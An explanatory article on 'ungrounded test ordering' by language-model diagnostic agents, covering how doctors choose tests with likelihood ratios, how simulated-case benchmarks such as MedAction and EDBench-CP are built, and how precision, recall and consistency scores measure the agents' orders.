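# Ungrounded test ordering by language models in clinical diagnosis

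## How doctors choose tests, and how language models are set the same task

Ungrounded test ordering is a fault in how large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work through a medical diagnosis. A model writes down the diseases that could explain a patient's condition, and then orders a blood test, a scan or a procedure that has no case-specific link to any of them. Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedAction*, list it among three recurring failures of models that have to choose their own tests. (The other two are poor revision of the diagnosis once results arrive, and losing track, over a long case, of what has already come back.)

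The usual exams for medical AI could not expose ungrounded test ordering. In each question, the model receives the history, physical findings and laboratory results all at once, so it only has to name the disease and never orders a test. High marks show that a model can interpret a finished workup (the whole sequence of tests for one patient). Planning a workup is a separate skill, which doctors also find hard.

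### The diagnostic cycle

When a patient arrives with a complaint, the doctor asks about it, examines the patient, and forms a differential, which is a ranked list of the diseases that could be responsible. The doctor then orders a test that would detect some of those diseases but not others, and uses the result to move diseases up, down or off the list. After that, the doctor either orders another test or stops.

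The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report from the main US scientific advisory body, describes the same loop more formally. Clinicians gather information, interpret it, form a working diagnosis, and keep asking whether they have reduced their uncertainty enough to make a good decision about treatment. They do not need to be certain, and a further test that could not change the decision has little value. The report also identifies test selection as a weak point, because there are now so many tests that non-specialists struggle to choose the right one.

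### What a result does to a probability

A hypothetical patient comes to an emergency department with chest pain. His differential includes a heart attack, a strained muscle and a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs. After hearing his story and examining him, the doctor estimates a 20% chance of an embolism, which is the pre-test probability. The obvious test is CT angiography, a scan that uses injected dye to show the arteries.

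Two numbers describe how good the scan is. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whose result is positive, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whose result is negative. Suppose they are 0.90 and 0.95. Now imagine 1,000 men exactly like this one:

- 200 have an embolism. The scan finds 180 of them and misses 20.
- 800 do not. The scan correctly clears 760 and wrongly flags 40.

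So 220 men get a positive result, and 180 of them, about 82%, have a clot. Of the 780 with a negative result, 20 have a clot, or about 2.6%. These percentages are the post-test probabilities. One scan has changed the man's probability of a clot from 20% to either 82% or 2.6%, and in both cases the doctor knows much better what to do next.

Doctors can reach the same answer without the imaginary crowd by using likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio compares how often a given result turns up in people with the disease and in people without it:

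positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18

negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity = 0.10 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.105

Bayes' rule, the general law for updating a probability on new evidence, then takes a simple form: post-test odds equal pre-test odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The rule needs odds, not probabilities. A 20% probability is odds of 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. Multiply by 18 and the odds become 4.5, which converts back to 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or 82%. Multiply by 0.105 instead and the answer is 2.6%. (The same ingredients go into expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that a test should bring.)

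The case is somewhat simplified. *The Potential Effect on the Number of Computerized Tomography Pulmonary Angiography* cites figures from Chooi and colleagues that put the scan's sensitivity at 96% to 100% and its specificity at 89% to 98%. The 20% is close to the rate in *Utilization of CT Pulmonary Angiography in Suspected Pulmonary Embolism*, which found a clot in 48 of 231 patients scanned at one urban emergency department. Rates elsewhere can be much lower. *Assessing D-dimer test specificity for pulmonary embolism diagnosis in emergency departments* confirmed an embolism in only 8.4% of 1,316 suspected cases. The bigger simplification is going straight to the scan, which keeps the arithmetic to one test. Under the American College of Cardiology's *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline* (2026), a patient whose probability is below 50% should first have a blood test for D-dimer,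 a protein fragment that the body releases as it breaks down a clot, and should go on to imaging only if the level is high.

The pre-test probability matters as much as the scan. If the man's chance of an embolism had been 2% instead of 20%, the same positive result would have raised it only to about 27%, and most positive scans in men like him would be false positives. A doctor who orders a test without first considering how likely the disease is cannot know what a positive result would mean.

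Now suppose the doctor also orders a thyroid test, and abnormal thyroid results are equally common in men with and without a clot. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so the probability of embolism stays at 20% whatever the result. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* labels a ratio of 1 "no diagnostic value", but that label applies to a test for a particular disease, not to the test in general. The same thyroid test would be sensible if an overactive thyroid were on the man's differential.

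Bayes' rule is a standard for judging test choice, but it poorly describes how doctors think. Few do this arithmetic at the bedside, and many get it badly wrong when asked to. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners, most of them physicians. One question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with perfect sensitivity and 95% specificity, and asked how likely someone with a positive result was to have the disease. The median answer was 95%. The correct answer is 2%, because testing 1,000 people would produce about 50 false positives and one true case. In a pneumonia scenario, the median pre-test estimate was 80%, compared with 25% to 42% in the published evidence. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of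 the test results* found the same tendency among 414 doctors in Istanbul.

### The harm in a test that cannot help

A thyroid test that leaves the probability of embolism at 20% may be wasteful, and it can also come back abnormal. Laboratories usually set the normal range for a blood test to cover the middle 95% of healthy people. As Timbrell (2024) explains in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*, about 5% of people with no disease therefore fall outside it. For *N* independent tests, the chance that a healthy person gets at least one abnormal result is 1 − 0.95^*N*, which is 23% for five tests, 40% for ten, and 64% for twenty.

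Panels of that size are common. Jørgensen and Lind (2022), in *Blood tests*, describe a 25-test dementia profile that general practitioners in the Copenhagen region can order with a few clicks. The risk of at least one chance abnormality is up to 72%. For a 40-test profile for vague symptoms, it is up to 87%. These are upper limits because blood test results are not fully independent. When one liver enzyme is high, for example, others often are too.

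The doctor then has to respond to the abnormal result, and may repeat the test, order a scan to explain it, or add a disease to the differential that doesn't belong there. *Managing laboratory test ordering* (Salinas, Torreblanca and colleagues, 2024) calls this long series of extra consultations and tests "Ulysses syndrome" and notes that it costs more than the needless test that started it. Relevant tests also produce false alarms. In the example, the CT scan wrongly flagged 40 men, but it also found 180 clots. The thyroid test had no such benefit to offset its false alarms.

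### How often doctors order the wrong tests

Any criticism of how language models order tests needs a comparison with doctors, who often order unnecessary tests themselves. *The Landscape of Inappropriate Laboratory Testing* (Zhi, Ding and colleagues, 2013) pooled 42 studies covering 1.6 million orders and found that, on average, 20.6% of the tests doctors ordered were not indicated. The figure was 43.9% for initial testing, when a patient first presents or develops new symptoms, and 7.4% for repeat testing. Initial testing is also closest to the task that researchers give language models.

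Doctors also fail to order almost half of the tests that are indicated, according to Zhi and colleagues, who put underuse at 44.8%. This estimate rests on only 18 measurements, compared with 114 for overuse, and the two percentages have different denominators, so they can't be added. Missing tests may well do more harm than unnecessary ones. *Laboratory Demand Management Strategies* (Mrazek, Haschke-Becher and colleagues, 2021) cites reviews of closed malpractice claims in which failure to order the right test contributed to 55% of missed or delayed diagnoses in outpatient care and 58% in emergency departments. A model that learned to order fewer tests across the board could easily make underuse worse.

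The measured rate of overuse depends heavily on how a study defines it. In their review, Zhi and colleagues found 44.2% overuse in studies that required a clear reason for each test, but 12.0% in studies that required only that there be no reason against it. The review excluded studies that covered only imaging, so it provides little evidence about scans.

In *Perception of usefulness of laboratory tests ordering by internal medicine residents* (Doi, do Vale and colleagues, 2021), 36 first-year residents at a São Paulo hospital reviewed 1,807 laboratory tests they had ordered and recorded at the follow-up visit how each had been useful. They judged 313 of the tests (17.3%) useless. Among the common tests, serum sodium was most often judged useless (42%), compared with 35.7% for free T4, a thyroid hormone. The most common use was ruling out a disease on the differential (26.7%). The residents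 were rating their own orders, so they probably rated them too favorably. They also already knew the results, so their ratings don't show whether they had a good reason to order each test.

Doctors order some tests for reasons unrelated to a differential. In *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management*, 87 primary care physicians gave their reasons for ordering diagnostic blood tests, and for 20% of patients the reason was reassurance. None of these studies checked orders against a list of suspected diseases that the doctor had written down at the time, so they give a rough sense of how often doctors order unnecessary tests or miss necessary ones, but not of how often their orders are ungrounded.

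### Simulated cases

Researchers cannot let an untested model order scans for real patients, so they use simulated cases built from past patients' records. The model receives a test result only after ordering that test. A diagnostic agent is a model that works through such a case over several turns, ordering tests and reading results before it gives a diagnosis.

Hsu and colleagues build their cases from published case reports. A language model splits each report into an opening description (complaint, history, physical examination) and a hidden menu of the tests the original doctors carried out, with their results. The agent sees only the opening. On each turn it must write a ranked differential, state the most important open question, and order tests in free text, giving a purpose for each. A separate component, called the oracle, looks up the order and returns either the stored result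 or a notice that the test is unavailable. The agent then revises its differential and repeats the process, for at most eight turns, before it commits to a diagnosis.

If the man with chest pain were such a case, an order for CT angiography would return his actual scan report, provided his doctors had scanned him. When orders are written in free text, the agent may write "CBC" where the record has "complete blood count". One version of Hsu and colleagues' system matches names using a list of synonyms, a search tool and finally a small language model that decides whether two names mean the same test. An order that fails to match comes back as unavailable, so the agent gets the same response whether the names didn't match or the test is missing from the record.

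Missing results are the awkward part of the design. The oracle in MedAction attributes them to equipment maintenance or a lack of specialised staff, and the prompt instructs the agent to treat the gap as a reason to consider other diagnoses. Unlike a broken scanner in a hospital, a missing result in a replayed case is often evidence about what is wrong with the patient, because the original doctors tended to order the tests that led to the diagnosis.

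Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, ran into this problem with SDBench, a set of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Their agent can ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis, and a second language model, the gatekeeper, answers from the full case file. At first the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when the file had no result. The agent could tell from this reply which lines of inquiry departed from the published case, and this discouraged reasonable alternatives. They therefore had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case, which means that some of the patient's results are not real. Physicians who checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, real and invented, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

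*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents EDBench-CP, a benchmark that replays 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain. When an agent orders a test that the treating team didn't, the benchmark returns a note that no result exists, charges the agent for the test and flags the step. The agent can therefore still learn which tests the team didn't order, but it is charged for each one it tries. It can take at most 20 steps. Because doctors write discharge summaries after the fact and often state the diagnosis in them, Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each opening history as it would have stood on arrival.

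Each of these systems ends with a grade for the final diagnosis. The grader is usually another language model, because it has to recognize different names for the same condition, such as "NSTEMI" and "acute non-ST-elevation myocardial infarction". Nori and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both use a five-point scale and count a 4 or a 5 as correct, reasoning that the errors this allows would leave the patient's care largely unchanged. Hsu and colleagues grade each diagnosis yes or no. But an agent can order a thyroid test, a scan of the wrong organ and ten needless blood tests, and still get full marks for correctly diagnosing an embolism. Counting the tests or adding up their prices would show the excess, but not whether the agent had a reason for any given order. Checking that requires the agent's differential, its list of suspected diseases, from the time of the order, and only some systems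 collect one. The basic prompt that Nori and colleagues gave to off-the-shelf models called for questions, tests and a diagnosis, but included no request for a differential. Hsu and colleagues required one on every turn, so each order can be compared with it.

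## What makes a test order ungrounded, and how it is measured

The label "ungrounded test ordering" comes from a failure analysis by Hsu and colleagues, who examined 222 cases from their own training set and counted 155, about 70%, as erroneous. They illustrated each of their three types of failure with an example from MedGemma, Google's open medical model.

The 70% is a share of cases and covers all three failures, which can occur together in one case. It is therefore not a rate of ungrounded ordering, which would have to be based on a count of orders.

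The failures also overlap. If the man with chest pain has a CT scan that shows no clot, but the agent keeps pulmonary embolism at the top of its differential, that is an unreliable update. If the agent then orders the same scan again because it has lost track of the first, it has also failed to stay coherent over several turns. If the scan instead shows pneumonia, and the agent orders a sputum culture without adding pneumonia to its differential, the order counts as ungrounded because it matches nothing on the list, even though the test is sensible and the mistake is in the list. Any measure that compares orders with a written differential will therefore also pick up errors in the differential.

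### Two conditions for a good order

A good test order is relevant to a disease the agent has listed, and at least one possible result would change the ranking of the diseases or what the doctor does next. An order that isn't relevant to any listed disease is ungrounded. An order that is relevant to a listed disease, but whose results would change neither the ranking nor the doctor's next step, is pointless for this patient.

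The definition includes "what the doctor does next" because a test can be worth doing even if it doesn't change the ranking of diagnoses. If embolism is already the most likely diagnosis at 60%, a positive scan raises its probability to about 96%, and the doctor can treat it with much more confidence.

The agent has to judge the second condition before it sees the result, so a scan was not a mistake just because it came back negative. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) turns the condition into a stopping rule. The agent orders another test only if at least one remaining test is likely to shift its current belief by a meaningful amount.

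Grounding also differs from appropriateness, the usual standard for doctors' orders. Salinas and colleagues adopt a definition of an inappropriate request as one made outside some form of agreed guidance. That definition compares the order with a guideline, whereas grounding compares it with the agent's own list of diagnoses, so an order can meet one standard and fail the other. For example, an agent that has listed only a heart attack and a strained muscle might order a D-dimer test. Guidelines could well support the test for this patient, but the agent has given no sign of suspecting a clot, so the order would be appropriate but ungrounded, and the agent may have picked the right test by luck.

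Several other kinds of order look ungrounded, or get lumped in with ungrounded ones, and are really something else. With a heart attack, a strained muscle and a pulmonary embolism on the man's differential, his agent might order any of these:

- A thyroid test is ungrounded, unless the agent adds an overactive thyroid to the list.
- A second D-dimer an hour after the first is redundant. It bears on embolism, but the answer is already in. Laboratories guard against this with what Salinas and colleagues call a minimum retest interval, the shortest sensible gap before repeating a given test in a given setting. The gap depends on the test. A second troponin (a protein that leaks from injured heart muscle) a few hours after the first is good practice, because the level takes time to rise.
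- A CT scan when the chance of embolism is only 2% is poor value. The link is clear, but even a positive result would probably be a false alarm, and the scan costs the patient radiation and an injection of dye.
- A creatinine test, which measures kidney function, is a routine safety check before the dye goes in.
- An ultrasound of the heart, after the scan has found a clot, helps to plan treatment by showing how hard the heart is straining.

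The safety check and the treatment-planning test are hard to classify under the definition. Creatinine doesn't help to tell an embolism from a strained muscle, so a strict reader would call the order ungrounded. But the test is indirectly connected to the differential, because the agent suspects a clot and needs to know about the kidneys before ordering a scan for it. An assessor can't tell this safety check from a test ordered out of habit unless the agent gives its purpose.

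### The case for screening broadly

A more serious problem with the first condition is that the right disease may not be on the initial differential, which is based on a complaint, a history and an examination. An agent that ordered only tests relevant to its list could spend the whole workup choosing between wrong answers. A routine blood count might reveal unsuspected severe anemia and add a new disease to the list, which would satisfy the second condition but fail the first.

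Hsu and colleagues consider it valid for a clinician either to screen broadly with routine laboratory tests before narrowing or to go straight to a targeted confirmatory test. Their prompt has a separate heading for "any broader workup" beyond the main orders. However, any test could then be justified as screening. Large panels produce false positives, and an agent that orders the same panel for every patient isn't responding to the case.

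One way to judge whether a broad first round of tests is justified is to have the agent state the probability that none of its listed diseases is right. The system in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) already does this, giving a probability for each disease in its differential and another for none of them being present. A high probability of "none" would give a stated reason for broad testing, but twenty tests would be much harder to justify if the agent put that probability at 1%. This wouldn't settle every case, but it would distinguish a deliberate search for other diseases from tests ordered automatically.

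### Overlap with the documented workup

The direct way to measure ungrounded ordering is to check each order against the differential and the purpose the agent gave. Some laboratories already run a crude version of this check on doctors' orders. At the Spanish hospital where Salinas and colleagues work, the computer system removes any vitamin D request that has no related diagnosis attached.

Hsu and colleagues collect everything that a direct check would need. But before scoring, a language model reduces the agent's whole response to a list of test names, under instructions to leave out purposes and reasoning. The names can then be matched only against the documented workup, the list of tests that the case report shows were done.

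The comparison gives precision, the share of the agent's orders that appear in the documented workup, and recall, the share of the documented workup that the agent ordered. Suppose the man's doctors did an electrocardiogram, a troponin, a D-dimer, a creatinine and a CT scan. If the agent orders the first three and a thyroid test, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%.

precision = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

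recall = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. The thyroid test lowered the agent's precision by a quarter, as it should have. But an ultrasound of the legs, a reasonable way to look for the source of a clot, would have lowered it by the same amount if the man's doctors hadn't done one. And if they had run a thyroid test out of habit, the agent would have earned credit for ordering one too.

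Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced this way of scoring test recommendations in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, which presents MedR-Bench, a benchmark with 957 diagnostic cases drawn from published reports. They take low precision, such as the 22.77% of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, as a sign that a model often recommends irrelevant examinations, but a test missing from the report may instead be one that another competent doctor would have ordered. They also note that case reports rarely record why the doctors chose a particular test, so the answer key contains almost no reasons to compare with the model's.

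Hsu and colleagues are more cautious in a later appendix, where they warn that overlap does not measure clinical appropriateness. The documented list can include redundant tests and tests done to manage the illness, and it can omit reasonable ones. Their matching rules also add some noise. An order for "MRI Brain" matches every specific type of brain MRI on the list, so an agent can raise its recall by naming tests broadly.

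*MedUPS* (2026) used a language model to sort the graded failures of a 27-billion-parameter medical model by cause. On questions about what to do next, the most common cause was a reference answer that the information in the question didn't determine. The rater was told not to call a failure clinical when in doubt, which favored the medical model, and no clinician checked the sorting. The result is still a reason to distrust a single documented path as the standard.

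Overlap also does not track diagnostic accuracy closely. On MedR-Bench, Hsu and colleagues report similar overlap F1 scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (0.51) and Baichuan-M3, a large Chinese medical model (0.52), but GPT-5.4 reached the right diagnosis in 81% of cases and Baichuan-M3 in 69%.

II-Medical-8B, the small medical model that Hsu and colleagues went on to train, is the clearest example of why it is hard to infer from these scores why a model orders tests. Before that training, it had a precision of 0.59 on MedR-Bench, the highest of any model they compared, but a recall of only 0.36. They interpret this combination as ungrounded ordering, but some arithmetic makes that doubtful and suggests instead that the model ordered too few tests. If the averages described one case with ten documented tests, II-Medical-8B would have found 3.6 of them with about 6 orders, so only 2.5 of its orders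 would have been off the list. GPT-5.4, with a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.56, would have made about 12 orders, more than 6 of them off the list.

Ungrounded ordering remains a possible explanation. A model that ordered a blood count and a chest X-ray for every patient, whatever it suspected, would often match the report because many patients have those tests. It would score high precision and low recall even though its orders had no link to its differential. A cautious model that ordered a few well-reasoned tests and stopped early could get the same scores. The pattern also disappears on Hsu and colleagues' other test set, 300 cases of rare disease, where the same model scored 0.45 on both measures. Deciding between the explanations would require comparing the orders with the differentials.

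The rate of unavailable orders, the share for which the stored case holds no result, mostly duplicates precision. If the oracle (the component that looks up results) returns a result only for tests on the documented list, then every order that lowers precision is also an unavailable order. In the example above, one order in four has no result, which is 1 minus the precision of 0.75. The two figures diverge mainly when the matching methods differ or when an agent repeats an order. Qiu and colleagues found that models allowed several rounds of requests often reordered tests whose results they already had or had already learned were unavailable. Repeating an order is a fault of memory, and the original order may still have been well founded.

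Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses*, suggest a better way to keep these records. An assessor notes whether the model made an essential request, whether it got an answer, and, if it didn't, whether the model, the simulator or an ambiguity caused the failure. Under their rubric, a good request still counts as good when no answer exists.

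### Reasoning–Action Consistency

Hsu and colleagues also designed a measure that does use the differential. Reasoning–Action Consistency, or RAC, relies on a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are diseases, findings and tests and whose links record how they are related. The distance between two nodes is the number of links on the shortest path between them. (A companion measure, Disease Trajectory Consistency, is the distance from the agent's leading diagnosis to the correct one.) For each turn *t* after the first:

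RAC(*t*) = (1 ÷ |Δb|) × Σ min h(*d*, *a*)

Here Δb is the set of diagnoses that the agent added to or removed from its differential since the previous turn, and |Δb| is its size. RAC is the average, over each diagnosis *d* in this set, of the distance h from *d* to the nearest test *a* that the agent ordered in the previous turn. A low RAC is supposed to mean that the agent changed its differential because of the evidence, and a high one that it did so arbitrarily.

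Suppose the agent orders a CT scan for the man with chest pain, and the scan is clear. The agent then removes pulmonary embolism from its list and adds pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. If embolism is 1 link from the CT scan in the graph and pericarditis is 3, RAC is (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2.

Suppose the agent also orders a thyroid test in the same turn, and that test is 4 links from embolism and 5 from pericarditis. The smallest distances are still 1 and 3, so RAC is still 2, and the turn's only ungrounded order goes unpenalized. For a given change in the differential, ordering more tests can improve RAC but never worsen it, because an extra test can lower the smallest distance to a diagnosis but can't raise it. If the agent ordered twenty more tests and one happened to be 1 link from pericarditis, RAC would improve to 1.

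A positive scan would move embolism to the top of the differential. But if the agent only reorders the diseases already listed, none enters or leaves, so Δb is empty. The formula then has nothing to average, and the most useful result in the workup would get no score.

The formula also omits the test results. If the scan shows a clot and the agent responds by ruling out embolism, the distance is 1 and RAC is excellent, even though the update is backwards. If the agent rules out embolism because the scan is unavailable, the score is equally good, although no evidence supports the change. Hsu and colleagues' prompt encourages this second kind of change.

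RAC's most important limitation for studying ungrounded ordering is that it depends on how the differential changed after the test, not on the reason the agent gave beforehand. If one agent orders a scan "to look for a clot" and another orders it "to check the thyroid", both get the same RAC if they then remove embolism. RAC can also be high when the order was sound and the fault lies in the later update. For example, an agent might choose a sensible test, get a normal result that changes little, and then add a remote disease after rereading the history. RAC is better understood as a rough check on whether changes to the differential stay near the tests, which has more to do with unreliable updating than with the choice of test.

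It is also unclear how high a RAC must be to count as bad. Correct samples from Baichuan-M3 averaged 3.3, slightly above the cut-off of 3 that Hsu and colleagues set for training data.

They report no comparison between RAC and doctors' judgment. *DIPSY* (2026) shows that such a comparison is feasible for psychiatric interviews, where the agent chooses questions instead of tests. Two psychiatrists rated 397 sets of diagnostic hypotheses and 351 follow-up questions from 46 interviews. The automatic scores correlated moderately with their ratings, at 0.43 for hypotheses and 0.46 for questions. The score for questions therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the psychiatrists' ratings. The psychiatrists didn't fully agree with each other (0.63 for hypotheses and 0.77 for questions, where 1 is perfect agreement), which limits how well any automatic score could do.

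*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* links tests more precisely to changes in the agent's diagnosis. The researchers query the agent's differential and its probabilities after every action to see how much each result changed the probability of each disease. Lipase and amylase, two enzymes from the pancreas, raised the probability of pancreatitis by 0.42 in patients who had it. Troponin raised the probability of a heart attack by 0.30. Clotting tests, including D-dimer, raised the probability of pulmonary embolism by only 0.10, which makes sense for a test that is mainly good at ruling a clot out. This method catches changes in ranking that RAC misses, and it would show that an irrelevant thyroid test left the probabilities unchanged. However, a well-chosen test can also change the probabilities very little, and because the probabilities are the agent's own, a badly informed agent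 could change them for the wrong reasons.

### Ratings of the orders and their reasons

Unlike an overlap score, a clinician can read a test order in context. The meaning of the clinician's rating depends on the question the clinician is asked.

In *DynamicDx* (2026), which tests diagnosis from video clips of patients, two raters scored lists of ten orders for each of 71 clips. They saw the video and the history but not the chart or the correct diagnosis, so hindsight couldn't bias them. They counted 3.4 to 3.6 unnecessary orders per list when the model had chosen the tests, 2.6 to 3.1 when the tests came from a checklist, and 5.8 to 7.7 when the list was random. The model clearly did better than chance, but the checklist had fewer unnecessary orders even though it presumably doesn't depend on what the model suspects. The number of unnecessary orders is therefore a poor measure of ungrounded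 ordering, because a list can look sensible to a doctor without following from anyone's differential.

The blinded clinician who checked Hsu and colleagues' models rated appropriateness, safety, redundancy and sequencing, but not whether an order followed from the diseases the model had listed. Jiang and colleagues' rubric does include this criterion, giving its top mark for test selection, 5 out of 5, to tests "explicitly linked to differential hypotheses", judged on the evidence available at that point in the case. A 4 requires a justification for each test, and a 2 is for tests that are vaguely appropriate but poorly targeted. The rubric also credits a justified decision not to test, which precision and recall do not. But the top mark also depends on cost, yield and the patient's circumstances, so a lower score could mean that the link was missing or only that the test was expensive. Jiang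 and colleagues have not yet tested whether different raters would agree when using the rubric.

*CAREAgent* (2026) grades the model's reason for each order separately from the order itself. The grader compares the reason with a reference reason and awards up to 5 points on each of four scales, including medical soundness. This would catch a poor reason, such as ordering a CT scan to check the thyroid. However, this method needs reference reasons, which published case reports seldom supply.

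A written reason may also have little to do with how the model chose the test. Jiang and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation may not reflect the factors that produced an answer, and they limit their rubric to what they call expressed clinical reasoning. A model could order the CT scan routinely, whatever the patient's history, then write "to exclude pulmonary embolism" because people often write that beside CT orders, and every rater would pass it. Jiang and colleagues say researchers would need to alter the evidence or the reasoning and observe the model's response to find out whether the suspicion of a clot led to the order. For example, they might rewrite the man's history so that a clot is no longer plausible and see whether the model still orders the scan.

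## What tests language models order in simulated and recorded cases

A precise but laborious test would be to rewrite one man's history and see whether the model still orders the scan. A cruder test uses many real patients who arrive with the same complaint but turn out to have different diseases. If a model orders much the same tests for all of them, its orders can't depend much on its working diagnosis.

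EDBench-CP, the chest-pain benchmark that Wu and colleagues built from a Boston hospital's records, allows this comparison. They tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 400 of the 9,302 visits. The models have between 4 billion and 109 billion parameters, and three had extra medical training. They did not test the strongest closed models. The 400 visits cover 19 groups of diagnoses, and in 139 of these visits the main diagnosis was time-critical, such as a heart attack, an embolism or a tear in the aorta.

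The agent sees the price of each order. An electrocardiogram costs $15, a chest X-ray $33, a blood draw $45 and a CT angiogram $281, based on what Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays. The history, physical examination and vital signs are free. The agent writes brief reasoning before each order but doesn't have to list a differential, and Wu and colleagues graded only the final diagnosis. Their results therefore show what the agents ordered and how much it helped, but not how often the orders were ungrounded.

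The agent's choice of blood panel reveals little about what information it was looking for. It can request any of ten panels, from troponin to thyroid, but it receives every result from that blood draw whichever one it names. The prompt explains this rule, so the agent has little reason to choose carefully. In one case, an agent requested troponin and received 36 results, including the raised D-dimer that led it to a clot. It might well have received the same 36 if it had requested a thyroid test.

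With text input only, the ten models did as follows:

| Model | Mean score (1 to 5) | Median cost | Orders with no result | Time-critical diagnoses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.33 | $105 | 11.4% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.25 | $374 | 20.9% | 24.5% |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 (medical) | 3.08 | $420 | 60.2% | 25.9% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 3.03 | $332 | 39.7% | 34.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.98 | $341 | 27.3% | 35.3% |
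| Llama-4-Scout | 2.97 | $328 | 17.8% | 39.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.91 | $425 | 32.6% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.86 | $419 | 31.3% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.82 | $389 | 44.6% | 36.0% |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 2.73 | $326 | 33.2% | 45.3% |

Qwen3.8-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the cheapest and most accurate model, but it was right for only about half of the patients. Most of the other models scored too close to those ranked next to them for the ranking to mean much.

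### Choosing tests and reading them

An agent that gets the diagnosis wrong may have ordered the wrong tests, or it may have ordered the right ones and misread them. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues ran each model on the same patients in three ways: with the opening history alone, with the results it chose to order, and with every result in the record at once. They then calculated how much of the possible benefit the model obtained when it chose for itself:

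share obtained = (score with own choices − score with no tests) ÷ (score with all tests − score with no tests)

Suppose a model scores 2.4 with no tests, 3.0 with the tests it chooses and 3.6 with the whole record. Its choices raised its score by 0.6 of a possible 1.2 points, or 50%.

All ten models scored about the same with no tests, but the spread between them roughly doubled when they had the whole record, so they differed more in how well they used evidence than in what they could guess from the history. When they chose their own tests, most obtained between 40% and 80% of the benefit of having the whole record. Qwen3.8-27B obtained 74%. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, was much better at interpreting a finished workup than at planning one, since it did about as well as the best models with the whole record but obtained only 27% of the benefit when it chose its own tests.

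Misreading was common too. In 45% of the cases that an agent got wrong, the same model also failed with the whole record.

The comparison doesn't measure test choice alone. The full record contains only tests that the doctors thought worth doing, so a model that finds a CT angiogram in it can infer that somebody suspected a clot. The full-record run also takes a single reply, whereas an agent choosing its own tests may go through 20 steps and lose track. Some of the lost benefit may therefore come from missing these hints or from the length of the conversation.

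Ordering more widely did not close the gap. Lingshu-32B had the lowest score even though it obtained 75% of the kinds of evidence available for its patients, the most of any model. Qwen3.8-27B obtained 52%.

### The same workup for different diseases

Ordering every study in a patient's record once would cost $608 on average. Six of the ten agents averaged $500 to $610 per patient, and each of the six diagnosed fewer than half of the patients correctly. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these agents order a fixed battery, a standard set of blood tests and scans, for most patients.

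Spending also barely changed with the disease. For all ten agents together, the median cost was between $290 and $412 in every group of diagnoses, while the median cost of the documented workup ranged from $438 to $862. Most agents' medians were near $341, the price of an electrocardiogram, one blood draw and a CT angiogram.

The similar totals don't show that the agents reproduced the doctors' workups, because the agents spent between 32% and 84% of the money, depending on the agent, on tests that returned nothing. Some uniformity is reasonable, since nearly everyone with chest pain needs an electrocardiogram and a troponin test, and an agent can't adjust its first orders to a disease it has no sign of yet.

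The CT angiogram is harder to defend as a routine test, but the prompt gives agents some reason to order it. Agents read that embolism, aortic dissection (a tear in the aorta's wall) and two other conditions "must be actively excluded before discharge", even when they are unlikely. A CT angiogram can show both embolism and dissection, so an agent that followed this instruction literally would have a reason to scan almost everybody. But that reason would be the same for every patient, and a grounded order needs a link to the particular case. The prompt also includes an instruction not to order everything.

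Qwen3.8-27B had the same prompt, and its spending varied much more. Its median spending was $341 for patients who turned out to have an embolism and between $60 and $276 in every other group.

One pair of runs closely resembles the experiment on the man with chest pain. A 62-year-old man had a dissection, and the software in the electrocardiogram machine had suggested an old heart attack. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B received an image of the tracing, it rejected that suggestion, suspected an embolism and ordered a CT angiogram, which showed the dissection. When the same model received only the machine's text, it accepted the suggestion, ordered troponin twice and diagnosed muscle pain. The orders changed with the suspected diagnosis, as they should, but two runs could also differ by chance.

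### Orders that return nothing

The share of orders that were for tests missing from the patient's record ranged from 11.4% for Qwen3.8-27B to 60.2% for Hulu-Med-30A3, a medical model. Like low precision, this share does not measure the rate of ungrounded ordering, because a model can have good reason to order a test that the record lacks. If the man's doctors had ruled out a clot with a D-dimer, an agent that suspected a clot and ordered a CT angiogram would get no result and still be charged $281.

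A test can also count as available when it matches no suspected disease. A thyroid panel ordered this way will usually return a full set of blood results. Scans are much more likely to be missing from the record. Only 18.1% of the 9,302 visits include a CT angiogram, so an agent that ordered one for every patient would usually get no result. Wu and colleagues treat predicting what the record contains as part of the task, but this rewards an agent for guessing what one group of doctors did.

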